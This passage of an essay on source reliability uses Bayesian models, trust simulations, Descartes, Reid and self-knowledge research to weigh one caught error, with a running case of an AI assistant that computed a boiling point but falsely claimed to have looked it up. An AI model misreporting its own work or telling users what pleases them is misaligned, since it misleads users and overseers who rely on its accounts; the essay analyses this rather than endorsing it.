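The legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, whom Posner quotes, dismissed the maxim as "primitive psychology". He also thought it superfluous, since it tells jurors only what they may do anyway. Notes to California's civil instructions by the Judicial Council of California (2016) quote a court making a similar point, that an "ordinary man of the world" hardly needs to be told to distrust someone he believes to be a liar. This is a fair objection to the permissive form, but the conditions still have some value, because a person who knows to distrust liars may need reminding that a wrong date is not a lie.

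Outside the courtroom, people use the maxim against whole bodies of evidence. The blog Respectful Insolence describes it as a favourite device of people who deny evolution or the Holocaust, who find an error in one source and dismiss the whole subject. The blog accepts the maxim as useful for judging witnesses but says that historians and scientists do not weigh evidence that way. The classification of errors explains why. When a survivor misremembers a year, the cause lies in her own memory and cannot affect railway records or documents that the perpetrators wrote. A forged fossil is not evidence against rocks that other people dug up and dated. But many published results sometimes do rest on one laboratory or one set of data, and then a single fault can affect all of them.

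### Liars who are sometimes right

Unlike a juror, who judges a witness once, someone who consults the same source every day can track how often it is right. In *Lying, more or less*, Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer used computer simulations to study a kind of liar that such a record is not enough to expose. This liar tells *partial lies*, which are statements that the speaker thinks more likely false than true and makes in order to deceive. Their example is a weatherman who puts the chance of rain at 30 per cent but forecasts rain because he wants an empty golf course. His lie will come true three times in ten.

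In the simulations, a magician picks one of eleven coins, whose chances of landing heads range from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. A player has to work out which coin it is. Before each toss the magician predicts the result, and the player adjusts her beliefs, first for the prediction and then for the toss. Her trust in him is the number of his correct predictions so far plus one, divided by his total predictions plus two. It therefore starts at 0.5, and at that level she ignores his predictions. Below 0.5, she treats each prediction as evidence for the opposite result. The researchers varied the coin, how often the magician lied and how he chose his lies, and ran each combination 1,000 times, with 500 tosses per run.

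Lies did little damage when the coin always landed heads and the magician always said "tails", because the player soon learned to reverse him. They also did little damage when the coin was fair, because she learned to ignore him. They did the most damage when the coin landed heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. In the simplest version, where the magician names the less likely side, the player failed to give the right coin even a 50 per cent probability in 19 per cent of cases. Players who ignored the magician always reached that probability.

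The model's formulas show how this happens when the true coin is the 70 per cent coin and the magician always says "tails". The player's trust settles near 0.3. She then expects to hear "tails" 58 per cent of the time if the coin is the 70 per cent one and 62 per cent of the time if it is the 80 per cent one, so each "tails" raises the odds of the 80 per cent coin against the true one by about 7 per cent. The toss then lowers those odds by only about 3 per cent on average, so over a few hundred rounds she becomes nearly certain of the wrong coin.

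Her distrust is accurate, but she misuses it. The magician would say "tails" about any coin that favours heads, so she learns nothing new from his two-hundredth "tails", yet she counts it as fresh evidence. A player who noticed the repetition would avoid most of the harm. Trpin and colleagues also found that a magician who honestly says "heads" every time about a 70 per cent coin does almost the same damage as the liar. So the simulations are at least as much about unqualified statements on uncertain matters as about lying.

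Other results limit the finding further. When the magician lied less consistently, the player mostly ignored him and the damage shrank. In more than 70 per cent of cases, listening to him also made players highly confident in the true coin sooner. When the researchers made the player trusting at first, the in-between lies were still the worst. But the player always sees the toss immediately, and the researchers offer their conclusion as a hypothesis to test on people. They concede that a source could earn trust with statements that anyone can check and then lie where nobody can. The chemist faces a similar risk even if her program does not intend to deceive, because she can check boiling points in a handbook but cannot check the new compound.

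### What kind of error the assistant made

The program calculated toluene's boiling point and wrote that it had looked the value up. Each kind of error could have produced that sentence.

It could have been something like a lie. Researchers have trained models to assert things that the models otherwise treat as false, so this isn't far-fetched. It needn't involve a wish to deceive. If the developers rewarded answers that people liked, and people like answers with a reference, the training could have had much the same effect as a motive. That would be a reason to doubt the answer about the compound too, because the chemist would also like to hear "yes, it will keep over the weekend".

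If the record of the calculation was missing or garbled when the program wrote the note, the error came from bad input, and the same problem affects other statements about what the program has done. The program may also have wrongly inferred that it had looked up the boiling point, since boiling points usually come from handbooks. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the note could have been a slip.

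The note seems most likely to be a stock phrase, written with indifference to whether it matched the log. The source was not indifferent to the boiling point itself, since it calculated the value. There is no calculation or lookup for the compound, so the "yes" may also be a phrase that merely sounded right.

To be sure of the class, the chemist would need to know:

- whether the log is complete, since a lookup that it failed to record would make the note true;
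- whether the program still had the record of its calculation when it wrote the note;
- whether the false note comes back when she asks the same question again in a new conversation;
- whether the program's false notes always make its answers look better supported, or err in both directions;
- what kinds of answer the developers rewarded in training.

She can repeat the toluene question a dozen times before six o'clock. If the false note never returns, it is more likely to have been a slip. If it returns every time, she can rule out a slip. Repetition won't show whether the cause is indifference or a trained habit of pleasing, and she would need the developers' help to find that out.

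## Calculating how far one error should lower trust

Whatever kind of error the chemist caught, she still has to decide how much it should count. A small probability model can help. It assumes that every source is either good, meaning right 95 per cent of the time, or poor, meaning right 60 per cent of the time. Before checking anything, a listener gives a new source a 0.9 probability of being good. These figures are arbitrary, and the same steps work with others.

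### One source and one kind of statement

Suppose 1,000 new sources each make one statement. About 900 of them are good, and they make 45 false statements between them. The other 100 are poor and make 40 false ones. Of the 85 sources that get their first statement wrong, 45 are good, so the probability that such a source is good is 45/85, or 0.53.

Bayes' rule is the general form of this sum:

P(good | error) = P(error | good) × P(good) / P(error)

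The vertical bar means "given". P(error) covers errors from both kinds of source, so with these figures the rule gives

P(good | error) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.1) = 0.045 / 0.085 = 0.53

The listener usually cares less about this probability than about whether the source's next statement will be true. The chance that it will be true is the average of 0.95 and 0.60, weighted by how likely each kind of source is. Before the error, this was 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915. Afterwards it is 0.785. The share of false statements the listener should expect has therefore risen from about one in twelve to more than one in five.

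An error lowers trust this much because a poor source is eight times as likely as a good one to make it (0.40 against 0.05). Each error therefore divides the odds that the source is good by eight. A correct statement is weaker evidence, since a good source is only about 1.6 times as likely as a poor one to make it, so it takes four or five correct statements to make up for one error. The order in which errors and correct statements occur doesn't change the result.

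If the source has made 19 correct statements, the odds that it is good have risen from 9 to 1 to about 56,000 to 1. An error then cuts them to about 7,000 to 1, so the source is still almost certainly good.

| Correct statements before the error | Probability that the source is good, after the error | Expected accuracy, after the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.785 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.858 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.921 |
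| 19 | above 0.999 | 0.950 |

So a mistake means little until we know how many other statements somebody has checked. The top row applies to the program's remarks about its own work if the chemist had never before compared them with the log, even after months of using the program.

### Carrying the result to a second kind of statement

The top row concerns the program's statements about itself. Extending the model to the program's statements about chemistry requires one more number. Let *s* be the probability that a single quality level applies to both domains, so that the program is either good at both or poor at both. Otherwise the two levels are independent, and each has a 0.9 chance of being good.

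After one error in the first domain, the expected accuracy in the second is

*s* × 0.785 + (1 − *s*) × 0.915

The last column below applies this to the chemist's compound, which had a 0.30 chance of keeping before she asked.

| *s* | Expected accuracy in the second domain | Probability that the compound keeps, given the "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.785 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.915 | 0.82 |

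The colleague who warned her that the cause of the error is still in the program was in effect arguing for a high *s*. But even when *s* is 1, the compound is still more likely than not to keep, given the program's "yes". One error reduces the program's value as a source of chemistry, but on these figures much of that value remains.

*On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021), a survey of how computer scientists model trust between programs, describes a similar approach. In hierarchical models, a higher-level quantity governs how an agent behaves in general, and its behaviour in particular dealings varies around that. The parameter *s* is cruder because it allows the two domains to be either identical or unrelated, with nothing in between.

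The error does not change *s*, because it is equally likely whether the domains share a level or have separate ones. In both cases the first domain has a 0.9 chance of being good, so the chance of an error there is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.085.

The same is true of a hundred errors, if they are all in the first domain. They lower trust in the second domain, because they make it nearly certain that the source is poor in the first, and it may be just as poor in the second. With *s* at 0.5, three errors in a row lower expected accuracy in the second domain to 0.76. But a list of a program's false remarks about itself, however long, does not help show that the fault extends to chemistry.

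Knowing how the source works can change *s* even if the source makes no further errors, and the source's own explanation apparently can too. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), language models gave less weight to an informant's other claims about nature when the informant credited a record of forecasts to a spirit than when the informant credited the same record to a measuring post.

Otherwise the listener needs results from both domains. Suppose *s* starts at 0.5 and the source has made one error in the first domain. The chance that its next statement in the second domain is wrong is 0.215 if the domains share a level and 0.085 if they are separate. An error there is about two and a half times as likely under a shared level, so it raises *s* to about 0.72. A correct statement has similar chances under a shared level (0.785) and separate ones (0.915), so it lowers *s* only to about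 0.46.

However many correct statements the source makes in the second domain, *s* never falls below about 0.37, because the one error in the first domain may have been a good source's rare lapse, in which case the source could be good at both. But after three errors in the first domain and ten correct statements in the second, *s* drops to about 0.03, because the source is then clearly bad in the first. Showing that two domains are separate therefore requires a poor record in one as well as a good record in the other, and estimating *s* for a real source requires many statements from both.

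The chemist already has one result from each, since the note about the handbook was false and the boiling point was right. These results put *s* at 0.46, the program's expected accuracy in chemistry at 0.88, and the chance that her compound keeps at 0.76. This calculation favors the program because it treats the boiling point of a common solvent and the stability of an unknown compound as the same kind of statement.

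### When the message is only hard to believe

So far the listener has known that the statement was false, but more often she only finds it unlikely. She then has to revise her opinions of the message and the source together, because each is evidence about the other. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives the example of a text message asking for money. A request from a family member may make you worry about them, while one from an acquaintance is more likely to make you suspect a scam. A scammer could pose as either, but a real acquaintance would hardly ever ask you for money.

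The two-type model can handle this as well. Suppose a new source asserts something that the listener thinks has a 0.1 chance of being true. Out of 10,000 such cases, the source would make the assertion in 1,680:

| | Message true | Message false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good source | 855 | 405 | 1,260 |
| Poor source | 60 | 360 | 420 |
| Total | 915 | 765 | 1,680 |

The probability that the source is good falls from 0.9 to 1,260/1,680, or 0.75, while the probability that the message is true rises from 0.1 to 915/1,680, or 0.54. The listener is right to trust the source less and believe the unlikely message more, though this seems inconsistent, because the listener doesn't know whether the source is bad or the unlikely message is true.

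The columns also give the probability that the source is good if she later learns whether the message was true. If it was false, the probability is 405/765, the same 0.53 as for any first error. If it was true, the probability is 855/915, or 0.93, so a surprising message that proves right should raise her trust in the source. A listener who dismisses the source at once and forgets why can't make that correction.

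People do adjust their trust in this direction, though the evidence that they lower it is mixed. Collins and colleagues had 131 people rate speakers' reliability from 0 to 10 before and after hearing each one make a claim. Expected claims, such as advice to drink plenty for a cough, raised the ratings by an average of 0.45, and unexpected ones, such as advice to take Valium for it, lowered them by 1.12. In a repeat with 79 people, expected claims raised the ratings by 0.51, but unexpected claims lowered them by only 0.2, too little to distinguish from no change.

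An unlikely message does not always count against its source. In *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, McGrew (2025) points out that a witness who reports the winning number in a fair lottery loses no credibility, although any particular number had a tiny chance of winning. This is because a witness who was guessing would have been just as unlikely to name that number. The two-type model does not capture this because it treats every question as yes or no, which leaves a careless source only one wrong answer to give.

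The table also assumes that whether the message is true is unrelated to how good the source is. That is reasonable for a compound, whose bonds don't depend on the program. But Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, note that if a psychologist is right that people suffer from confirmation bias, the psychologist is less likely to be reliable too. Self-reports can break the assumption more directly. "I rarely make mistakes" describes the quality the listener is trying to estimate, so she cannot use the table for it.

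### Two published models of an unreliable source

The 0.60 for a poor source was arbitrary, and the two models that Collins and colleagues compared use different assumptions. *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) assumes that a reliable instrument is never wrong, and that an unreliable one says "yes" with some fixed probability *a*, whatever the truth. If *h* is the claim's prior probability and *r* is the probability that the source is reliable, then after a "yes"

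P(reliable | yes) = *hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*)

Trust falls whenever *h* is smaller than *a*, that is, when a random answerer is more likely to say "yes" than the claim is to be true. With *h* at 0.1, *r* at 0.8 and *a* at 0.5, trust drops from 0.8 to 0.44, while the probability of the claim rises to 0.5. If a second, independent witness agrees, the probability of the claim rises to 0.9 and trust in the first witness returns to 0.8. Another independent witness who agrees raises trust in the first to 0.88. McGrew describes this as giving back credibility that one witness lost. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested the model on people and report support for its account of how they revise a source's reliability.

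The parameter *a* is useful for thinking about a source that tends to say yes. Bovens and Hartmann show that if a listener already doubts an instrument, and it would probably say "yes" even if broken, a second "yes" about a different prediction of the same hypothesis can make the hypothesis *less* likely, because the instrument starts to look as if it says yes to everything. A program trained to please its users might deserve the same suspicion.

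The model's drawback is that it assumes a reliable source is never wrong, so one proven error reduces the probability of reliability to zero, and no later record can raise it again. This is the old compulsory courtroom rule, except that it applies whether or not the witness lied. Bovens and Hartmann present the perfect instrument as an idealisation, and it works well enough when the listener never finds out for certain whether a report was wrong, but it is unsuitable for someone who has caught a source in an error.

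Olsson (2013), in *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization*, sets out the other model. Here the listener spreads her belief over every possible accuracy, from always right to always wrong. Vallinder and Olsson (2014), in *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence*, give the reason: earlier models had room for truth-tellers and randomisers, but not for half-reliable sources or systematic liars. If *c* is the listener's probability for the claim and *t* the average of her beliefs about the source's accuracy, then hearing the source assert the claim changes *c* to

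*ct* / (*ct* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *t*))

The chemist used this calculation to get from 0.30 to 0.79 with a source she took to be 90 per cent accurate. Olsson adds that *t* itself changes. It rises if the listener already thought the message more likely true than false, and falls if she thought it more likely false. The size of the change depends on how settled her opinion of the source was.

Suppose she starts with beliefs that lean towards reliability and average two-thirds, as Merdes and colleagues do in their simulations. If she can check each statement, *t* is the number of correct statements plus two, divided by the total number plus three. If the first statement is wrong, *t* falls to 0.5. If the second is wrong too, it falls to 0.4, and she starts treating what the source says as evidence of the opposite, like the player with the magician. That seems hasty. It happens because her starting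 beliefs give real weight to the possibility that the source is wrong more often than right, which few people would do for a handbook or a colleague.

The model gives more sensible results for long records. Because it allows a fuller range of reliabilities, one error after 19 correct statements lowers *t* from 0.955 to 0.913. The same error made almost no difference in the two-type model, partly as an artefact of allowing only two reliabilities, 60 and 95 per cent. Once the listener has ruled out 60 per cent, she can only conclude 95, even if the source is right 90 per cent of the time.

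Olsson's model has a worse problem when the listener cannot check anything and judges the source by her own opinions. Olsson admits that this can mislead someone whose own investigations always give the right answer. If she starts out thinking the truth unlikely and has little firm trust in her methods, each correct result makes her trust them less. Eventually she treats correct results as evidence for the opposite and becomes more and more confident in a falsehood.

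Merdes and colleagues simulated listeners who heard ten reports on one question from a single source and could not check them. Listeners who began with no opinion on the question and revised their trust after each report, using either model, were hardly more accurate than listeners who kept their trust fixed at 0.66. None of them coped with a consistent liar. A listener who mildly trusts the liar at first and hears the same lie ten times becomes convinced that the lie is true and that the liar is reliable, since everything he says now agrees with what she believes. Telling the listeners who used Olsson's model how often such claims are true in general helped in some cases, but they still made large errors about liars.

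So we can't use the formulas to learn how accurate a source is from statements we haven't checked. The chemist can learn more from her log and handbook than from thinking about how plausible the program sounds.

### Lies, easy questions and errors that someone went looking for

The two-type model assumes that a source of a given quality is equally likely to be wrong on every statement, but a liar is more likely to lie when he has more to gain. Suppose a builder is honest about nineteen small repairs and then falsely says that the whole roof needs replacing. Based on the small repairs, the model would give his claim about the roof a 0.95 chance of being true, even though he stands to make the most money by lying about the roof.

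Researchers have built models in which a source can be unreliable in more than one way. In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) asked people to learn which sources lied and which reported with a bias. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* separates a political source's bias from a lack of expertise, and one of its studies tests how people's inferences from a claim about one government policy affect their response to a claim about another. Separating bias from expertise would help with the builder, because he knows a great deal about roofs and the reason to doubt him is his bias.

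Questions also differ in difficulty. Suppose the 19 correct statements answered easy questions, such as the boiling points of common solvents, which a good source would get right 99 per cent of the time and a poor one 95 per cent. Those answers would be weak evidence of which kind of source this is. One error on an ordinary question would then leave the probability that the source is good at 0.71, compared with more than 0.999 in the model.

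Palonen (2016), in *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events*, shows how much an estimate of trust can depend on ignoring difficulty. Palonen asks how far to believe a single report of a rare event after a great many reports of ordinary ones. A long uniform record suggests that the reports are accurate, and the probability of the rare event is then near 0.5. If three earlier reports of such events turned out to be false, the probability is still about 0.2. Palonen concludes that a few false reports make no significant difference, but a fall from even odds to four to one against seems significant. The calculation also assumes that witnesses are as likely to be wrong about an ordinary event as about a rare one. In the terms used above, it sets *s* to 1 for the two kinds of report. Palonen says that anyone who assumes otherwise needs a clear reason, but assuming equal error rates should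 require one too.

The model also goes wrong when somebody has chosen which errors to mention. Suppose a rival of the program's makers checks 20 of its statements and tells the chemist only that he found a false one. If she treats this as her first observation of the program, she will lower the probability that it is good from 0.9 to 0.53. But a good source has a 64 per cent chance of making at least one error in 20 statements, and a poor source is almost certain to, so his report should lower the probability only to 0.85. If he had also told her that the other 19 statements were correct, the probability should have risen above 0.999.

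Trial lawyers work much as the rival does. According to Di Bello, in *A Probabilistic Analysis of Cross-examination Using Bayesian Networks*, they learn to ask only questions whose answers should weaken the other side's case. A juror who hears a witness stumble once after a day of such questions should discount the mistake somewhat, because the questioning was long and hostile.

An error found after a long search is therefore weaker evidence than one found at the first check. If the note about toluene was the first one the chemist compared with the log, she can give the error its full weight. If she had already compared a dozen others and found them accurate, she should count those as evidence too.

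## Whether people's reports about themselves and about the world share a cause

How much the chemist's doubts about the handbook note should make her doubt the program's chemistry depends on *s*, the probability that one quality level covers both domains. To estimate *s*, she would need to know what produces each kind of statement and whether one fault could cause errors in both. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked this about people.

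### Descartes and Reid

In *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), Descartes sets out to test everything he believes. He begins with his senses, which have sometimes misled him, and decides it is prudent not to place "absolute confidence in that by which we have even once been deceived".

This only rules out absolute confidence in a source that has erred, so a person can follow it and still expect the source to be right nineteen times in twenty. Descartes also limits it in the next paragraph. He writes that his senses mislead him about things that are tiny or far away, but that this hardly gives him a reason to doubt that he is sitting by the fire in his dressing gown. In effect, he sorts what he perceives into domains and finds errors in only some of them.

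Descartes extends the doubt with further arguments, which are about causes. He has dreamt that he was sitting by the fire when he was in bed, so a dream could also produce his belief that he is sitting there now. But two and three make five even in a dream, so to doubt arithmetic he has to question whatever made his mind. An all-powerful God could have made him go wrong every time he adds two and three, and if something less powerful made him, he thinks he is even more likely to be badly made. The same maker would be responsible for his eyesight and his arithmetic, so this is an argument from a shared cause, but it shows only that such a cause is possible. Descartes admits that his old opinions are still highly probable. He says he can safely distrust them because he is looking for knowledge and does not have to act, but the chemist does have to act, and by six o'clock.

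The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid gave the idea its best-known form in 1764, in a passage included in *The Philosophy of Reid*. A sceptic tells Reid to give up every belief that does not rest on reason, including his belief in the objects he sees. Reid asks why he should trust reason more than perception, since both came "out of the same shop". If the maker gave him "one piece of false ware", Reid argues, the maker could have given him another.

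Reid was arguing for the opposite conclusion to that of the colleague who told the chemist that the fault is still in the program, although out of context the two sound alike. His opponent trusted reason and rejected the senses, and Reid replied that nobody is entitled to trust one and reject the other. Reid trusted both. In *Reid's Defense of Common Sense*, Magnus presents the argument as a choice between trusting all, none or some of our natural faculties. Someone who trusts none has no grounds for believing or doubting anything. Someone who trusts only reason has to explain why, and can't do it by pointing out that the senses make mistakes, because reason makes them too. Derek Brookes calls the special treatment of reason "rationalistic imperialism" in the introduction to his edition of Reid's *An Inquiry into the Human Mind on the Principles of Common Sense*.

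As Magnus says, the argument is conditional. It gives people who already trust reason grounds for trusting their senses, but it doesn't work against someone prepared to reject both.

### Why a common origin is not enough

Things with a common origin share some faults but not others. Rancid butter will spoil both a baker's croissants and his shortbread, but if he overbakes the croissants, the shortbread may still be excellent. Eyes and ears develop in the same embryo from the same genes, yet plenty of short-sighted people hear well.

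How well a mind knows itself and how well it knows its surroundings are separate facts, and we have to investigate each one. A creature could be good at both, bad at both, or good at only one. A hawk might spot a vole from a hundred metres up but, if it could talk, give a nonsensical account of why it picked that vole. A prisoner who has spent years in a dark cell watching his own moods might describe them exactly but misjudge the distance to the door. Natural selection gives some reason to expect more creatures that know only their surroundings well than creatures that know only themselves well, because a bird has to judge distances to eat but doesn't have to understand its own choices.

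Even if a person's reports about themselves and about the world come from the same source, we can't determine the value of *s* without evidence about the reports themselves. None of this shows that people are like the hawk.

If a shared cause makes a person's wrong reports count against their other reports, then their correct reports also count in favour of the others. Most people see, remember and do arithmetic correctly far more often than they make mistakes.

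### Distrust that undermines itself

Anyone who catches one error and decides that none of their faculties deserves any trust has used some of those faculties to catch it. Descartes knows that dreams deceive him because he remembers dreaming and then waking up. As Magnus points out, if Descartes then rejects memory, he loses his evidence for the doubt. *Reasoning* (2006), a modernised text of one of Reid's later essays, makes a similar complaint about David Hume's scepticism. Reid thinks that using reason to prove that reason has no force is like claiming to see clearly that you and everyone else are blind.

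A sceptic can answer this by assuming, for the sake of argument, that all her faculties are reliable, and then showing that they contradict one another. A stick half in water looks bent but feels straight, so sight and touch cannot both be right about it. This reasoning is good, but it shows only that at least one of the two is sometimes wrong, so it supports partial distrust, which was never in dispute.

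The self-defeat objection applies only when someone rejects a source they relied on to find the error. The chemist found the program's error from a log and her own observation, so she could reject everything the program writes without contradicting herself. If there had been no log, and the program had written a minute later that it had not really opened the handbook, she would be relying on one of its self-reports to reject another.

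### The reasons people give for their choices

Philosophical argument leaves *s* open, so we need evidence from cases where people are wrong about themselves. The classic evidence is in Nisbett and Wilson's review *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which argues that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. We also need to know how the same people did on matters outside their own heads. That wasn't Nisbett and Wilson's main interest, but their experiments give some answers.

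Researchers set up a table in a shop with four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. In a similar test with four different nightgowns, the 378 participants also tended to favour the right. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

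These shoppers were wrong about the stockings as well as themselves, since no pair was better than the others. The order of the stockings swayed their judgement, and because they did not notice this, they then explained the judgement wrongly. Nisbett and Wilson guess that people who are used to shopping around hold off choosing the things they see first. The two errors share a cause, but a narrow one, which gives reason to doubt these people's judgements of other goods in a row but not their reading of a price tag.

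Nisbett and Wilson (1977) found the same combination in a study of first impressions, *The Halo Effect*. They showed students one of two interviews with the same college teacher, who was friendly in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the friendly version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, and those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group also got the direction of influence backwards, saying that his accent and looks had made them dislike him.

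In other experiments, people were wrong about themselves but right about everything else the researchers checked. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name things such as a detergent. Learning the pairs doubled the share who gave the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent on average. When asked why they had said "Tide", students said it was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it, and almost never mentioned the word pairs. Nearly all of them could still recall nearly all of the pairs, but they didn't recognise the pairs' effect on their answers.

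Norman Maier's 1931 experiment, which the review also describes, is closer to the chemist's case. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Most of them soon tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which other trials had shown did not help. All of these people credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played any part. Their solution still worked, just as the program's boiling point was right.

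People can also report an influence that never happened. Ninety students watched a short documentary, some of them while a power saw ran in the corridor. Of those who heard the saw, 55 per cent said that the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, but their ratings were no lower than those of the students who had not heard it.

### Where the explanations come from

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows studied how people arrive at such explanations. They gave women a long file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor, and varied five details, such as whether she was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how details of that kind would affect someone's opinion. Nisbett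 and Bellows compared both sets of answers with the real effects, calculated from the ratings.

| Rating | Correlation of the women's reports with the real effects | Correlation of the women's reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The women's reports matched outsiders' guesses much better than they matched the truth, except about intelligence, where the outsiders were right too. Their guesses about intelligence had a correlation of 0.98 with the real effects, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together exactly and 0 that they are unrelated. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups answered the same way, by judging how plausible it is that a detail of that kind would sway somebody. It is common knowledge that good grades make a person seem intelligent,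 but fewer people know that expecting to meet someone, another of the five details, tends to make you rate them more favourably.

If that is right, people make these errors when explaining why anyone does something, whether themselves or someone else. So a man who misexplains his own choice of stockings will probably misexplain his neighbour's too. The review gives an example from research by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who showed that people are less likely to help a stranger in distress when others are present. Participants insisted that the other people had made no difference to them. People who only heard the experiments described said that the presence of others would make no difference to themselves or to anyone else.

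### Objections to Nisbett and Wilson

Much of this evidence compares groups, so it doesn't show which individuals were wrong. Of every hundred students who had learned the word pairs, about twenty gave the expected answer, but about ten would have given it anyway. A student who explained that he said "Tide" because his mother used it may have been right. The job-applicant study is also limited, because each correlation rests on only five details and has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual level. The low correlations are therefore compatible with anything from complete ignorance to fairly good self-knowledge. The averages also hide anything each woman knew about how she differed from the others. Critics who reanalysed the data found clear evidence that the women had some access to their own mental processes.

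A commenter on a post by Yvain asks whether the few people who notice an influence might account for the whole effect. The example is an experiment in which people who had taken a dummy pill that supposedly caused palpitations and trembling put up with four times as much electric current as the others, presumably because they blamed the pill for how they felt. Only three of the twelve who took it said afterwards that they had blamed the pill. If the other nine had tolerated only the usual current, those three would each have had to take about thirteen times that amount to explain the difference. That seems unlikely, but the review does not give the individual figures that would settle it.

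Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some people may have denied the effect of position because they did not want to look foolish. They also say they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results are weak evidence of how often people misexplain their choices in ordinary life. Their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They note that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers can report with some accuracy how much weight they give to different pieces of information, and attribute this to training in explicit rules for what ought to count.

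*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises the philosophical objection that the experiments were never about introspection. It argues that the position of the stockings was a cause of the decision but not part of the decision process, so failing to detect it does not show that people are blind to the process itself. A shopper might know quite well that she compared the textures, hesitated and settled on the fourth pair. The paper also argues that researchers have confused introspection with reasoning and with looking back on an event. This is a good reason not to conclude that people know nothing about their own minds. It matters less to someone deciding what to believe, because "I chose them for the knit" is just as false whatever we call the method that produced it. If anything, the objection narrows the range of things people report wrongly, and so gives even less reason to suspect their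 eyes or memory.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) write in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article is perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, but that no experimental programme had continued its work. Their own method, choice blindness, avoids the problem with averages because the experimenter knows in each case that the person's explanation cannot be right.

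In the original experiment, published a year earlier, 120 people looked at fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and picked the more attractive face in each pair. For three pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, or about 26 per cent if we count everyone who claimed afterwards to have suspected something. In the other cases they explained a choice they had not made, and some of them praised details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues later compared the wording of these explanations with that of explanations for real choices, and found very few differences.

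Here the same people did make an error about the outside world first, when they failed to notice that the photograph in front of them was not the one they had pointed to a few seconds before. With that wrong information, even an honest explanation was likely to be false, so this is an input error that affected a self-report. The mistake is a reason to doubt what they would say about which faces they had chosen on the other trials, but the person who mentioned earrings could see them clearly. The experimenters did not separately test whether people who missed more swaps had worse eyesight or a worse memory for faces.

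### Current experience

Nisbett and Wilson thought people know their own sensations, emotions and plans better than any observer, and are ignorant only of the processes behind them. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, doubts that they have even this knowledge. He thinks people make large mistakes about their current experience, even when they are calm and paying attention.

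One of Schwitzgebel's examples is about vision. Most people he asks say that they see a wide area clearly at any one time, perhaps a square foot of their desk. They can test this by drawing a playing card without looking at it, fixing their eyes on something straight ahead, and moving the card slowly in from the side at arm's length. Most people are astonished by how close to the centre the card has to come before they can tell a jack from a queen. The eye picks out fine detail only in an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. Schwitzgebel suspects that people overlook this because they check whether part of a scene is clear by looking straight at it, which makes it clear.

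On this account, people are wrong about their vision partly because their eyes work so well. If their eyes could not move quickly to whatever interested them, they would find out how small an area they see clearly.

Schwitzgebel also uses disagreement as evidence. At a seminar in 2002, philosophers of mind spent a week on whether thinking has an experience of its own, beyond mental images, inner speech and feelings. Seventeen said that it does and eight disagreed. He argues that unless people's minds differ enormously, somebody must be badly wrong about something that goes on in them all day. He points out that the same people would easily have agreed about the seminar table.

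Schwitzgebel did not measure how accurate anyone was about tables, so the contrast between the two domains rests on common experience. The poll also cannot show which side was wrong, and some of the dispute may have been about words. People gave up their belief in a wide area of clear vision after Schwitzgebel coached them, and he admits he hopes he did not browbeat them. He replies that if the coached view is mistaken, then careful introspection misled him and everyone he convinced. This reply is fair as long as the disagreement is real and not just about words.

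He explains people's confidence in themselves by saying that nobody ever shows us we were wrong about our own experience, so we grow careless. This would also explain a difference between reports about ourselves and reports about the world. Nisbett and Wilson say much the same about the reasons people give for their behaviour. A man who blames his insomnia on stress can always find some stress, and if he sleeps well in the worst week of his life, he can say that he was exhausted. Mistakes about what we see are corrected all the time. Reid remarked that if he resolved not to believe his senses, he would break his nose against the first post in his way.

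Schwitzgebel also suggests that people often work out what they are experiencing from what they know about the world. For example, he knows there is cheese in his burrito and concludes that it must taste cheesy. If he is right, mistakes about the world will lead to mistakes about experience, but not necessarily the reverse.

### Eyesight, memory and arithmetic

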